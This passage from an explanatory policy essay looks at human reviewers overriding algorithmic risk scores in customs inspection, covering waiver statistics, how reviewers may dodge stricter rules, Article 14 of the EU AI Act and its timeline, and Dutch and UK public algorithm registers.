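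Defined reasons become useful once the agency can compare them with findings. Suppose that of the 200 waivers in the informed swap, 120 were for data errors and included 1 problem, 60 were for trusted traders and included 5, and 20 were for other reasons and included none. The overall problem rate is 3%, but the rate for trusted-trader waivers is about 8%, close to the 10% among the declarations that reviewers brought in. Those waivers may be adding very little. Even if officers examined all 60, the plausible range for the trusted-trader rate would be about 3% to 18%, so the agency would need several months of data before changing its rules.

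### Would stricter rules drive overrides underground?

A reviewer who dislikes the form can leave the item in its lane and barely examine it, which needs no reason or approval.

In the earlier example of an adverse swap, reviewers waive 200 declarations that contain 40 problems. Officers examine the other 800 and find 80 problems, a hit rate of 10%. A new rule then requires approval for waivers, and formal waivers fall to 100. The other 100 declarations get a nominal examination that misses all 20 of their problems. The same 40 problems get through, but the records now show half as many waivers and a hit rate of 8.9% (80 in 900). The rule therefore seems to have reduced overriding and the score to have become less accurate. A random check of waived shipments would miss these nominal examinations, because the 100 declarations are now listed as examined.

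There is some evidence that people find ways around restrictions like these. Inspectors in Senegal left many more of the audits selected by the score undone than of the audits they chose themselves. In Madagascar, customs staff switched off GasyNet's notices after losing control of who inspected what. Neither case shows that a form or an approval rule caused the evasion, but both make the objection credible.

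Supporters of a reserved share can reply that it lets inspectors use their discretion openly. An inspector who is sure that a certain firm is cheating can put it on her list instead of neglecting another case to make time for it. But in Senegal, inspectors had a large share to themselves and still neglected the cases chosen by the score, though they might have neglected even more without that share. A reserved share also doesn't help an officer who wants to release a shipment, whether because she knows it is harmless or because someone has paid her.

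Agencies therefore also need a quick formal waiver. If a waiver takes ten seconds to record, an honest reviewer has little reason to fake an examination. Because a dishonest reviewer may still have a reason, the agency should have a second officer re-examine a few items recorded as "conform" before they leave.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially with systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers. These measures must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

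Article 14 guarantees that reviewers can override the system, but it doesn't require them to record a reason or anyone to check whether overrides help. A system that made reviewers explain only their disagreements would still let them reverse its output. Such a design arguably encourages the automation bias the article warns about, but the text doesn't settle the point.

The article doesn't cover many of the scores used for triage. The Act's Annex III includes assessing the risk posed by people entering the EU, helping to decide asylum claims and public benefits, and triaging emergency patients, but it doesn't list scoring cargo. A recital, which guides interpretation, adds that systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The Act doesn't cover the Home Office's tool unless the tool's output is used in the EU.

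The requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*). For AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, the date is August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). Systems already on the market have separate transition rules.

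### What public registers reveal

Dutch customs handles over 700 million declarations a year. Its page in the national Algorithm Register, *Customs*, explains that algorithms, "together with other signals", determine which consignments are checked. The page lists dozens of algorithms, most of which help staff select goods by risk. A few work differently, such as one for pet animals that selects every relevant consignment, so an upward override would add nothing and only waivers would matter.

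The public can learn from the phrase "together with other signals" that the algorithm isn't the only influence on who gets checked, but not whether an officer can release a selected consignment or how often that happens. The impact assessment field is empty for dozens of the algorithms that the register classes as "impactful", although an assessment may exist elsewhere.

The UK has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* describes it as mandatory for central government departments and encourages other public bodies to take part. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* says the commitment covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*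 (2025) counted 26 newly published records from central government and its agencies, and 10 from devolved and local government. One record describes a risk rating that helps the vehicle standards agency decide which garages to visit to check their roadworthiness testing.

Registers would be more useful for judging overrides if agencies also reported how many items reviewers moved in each direction and what share of the randomly checked items had problems. Agencies may object that publishing more would help people evade the system, which is the reason the Home Office gave for withholding details of what its tool recommends. Privacy International replied that a general description of the recommendations doesn't explain how the tool reaches them. A yearly count of overrides would reveal even less.
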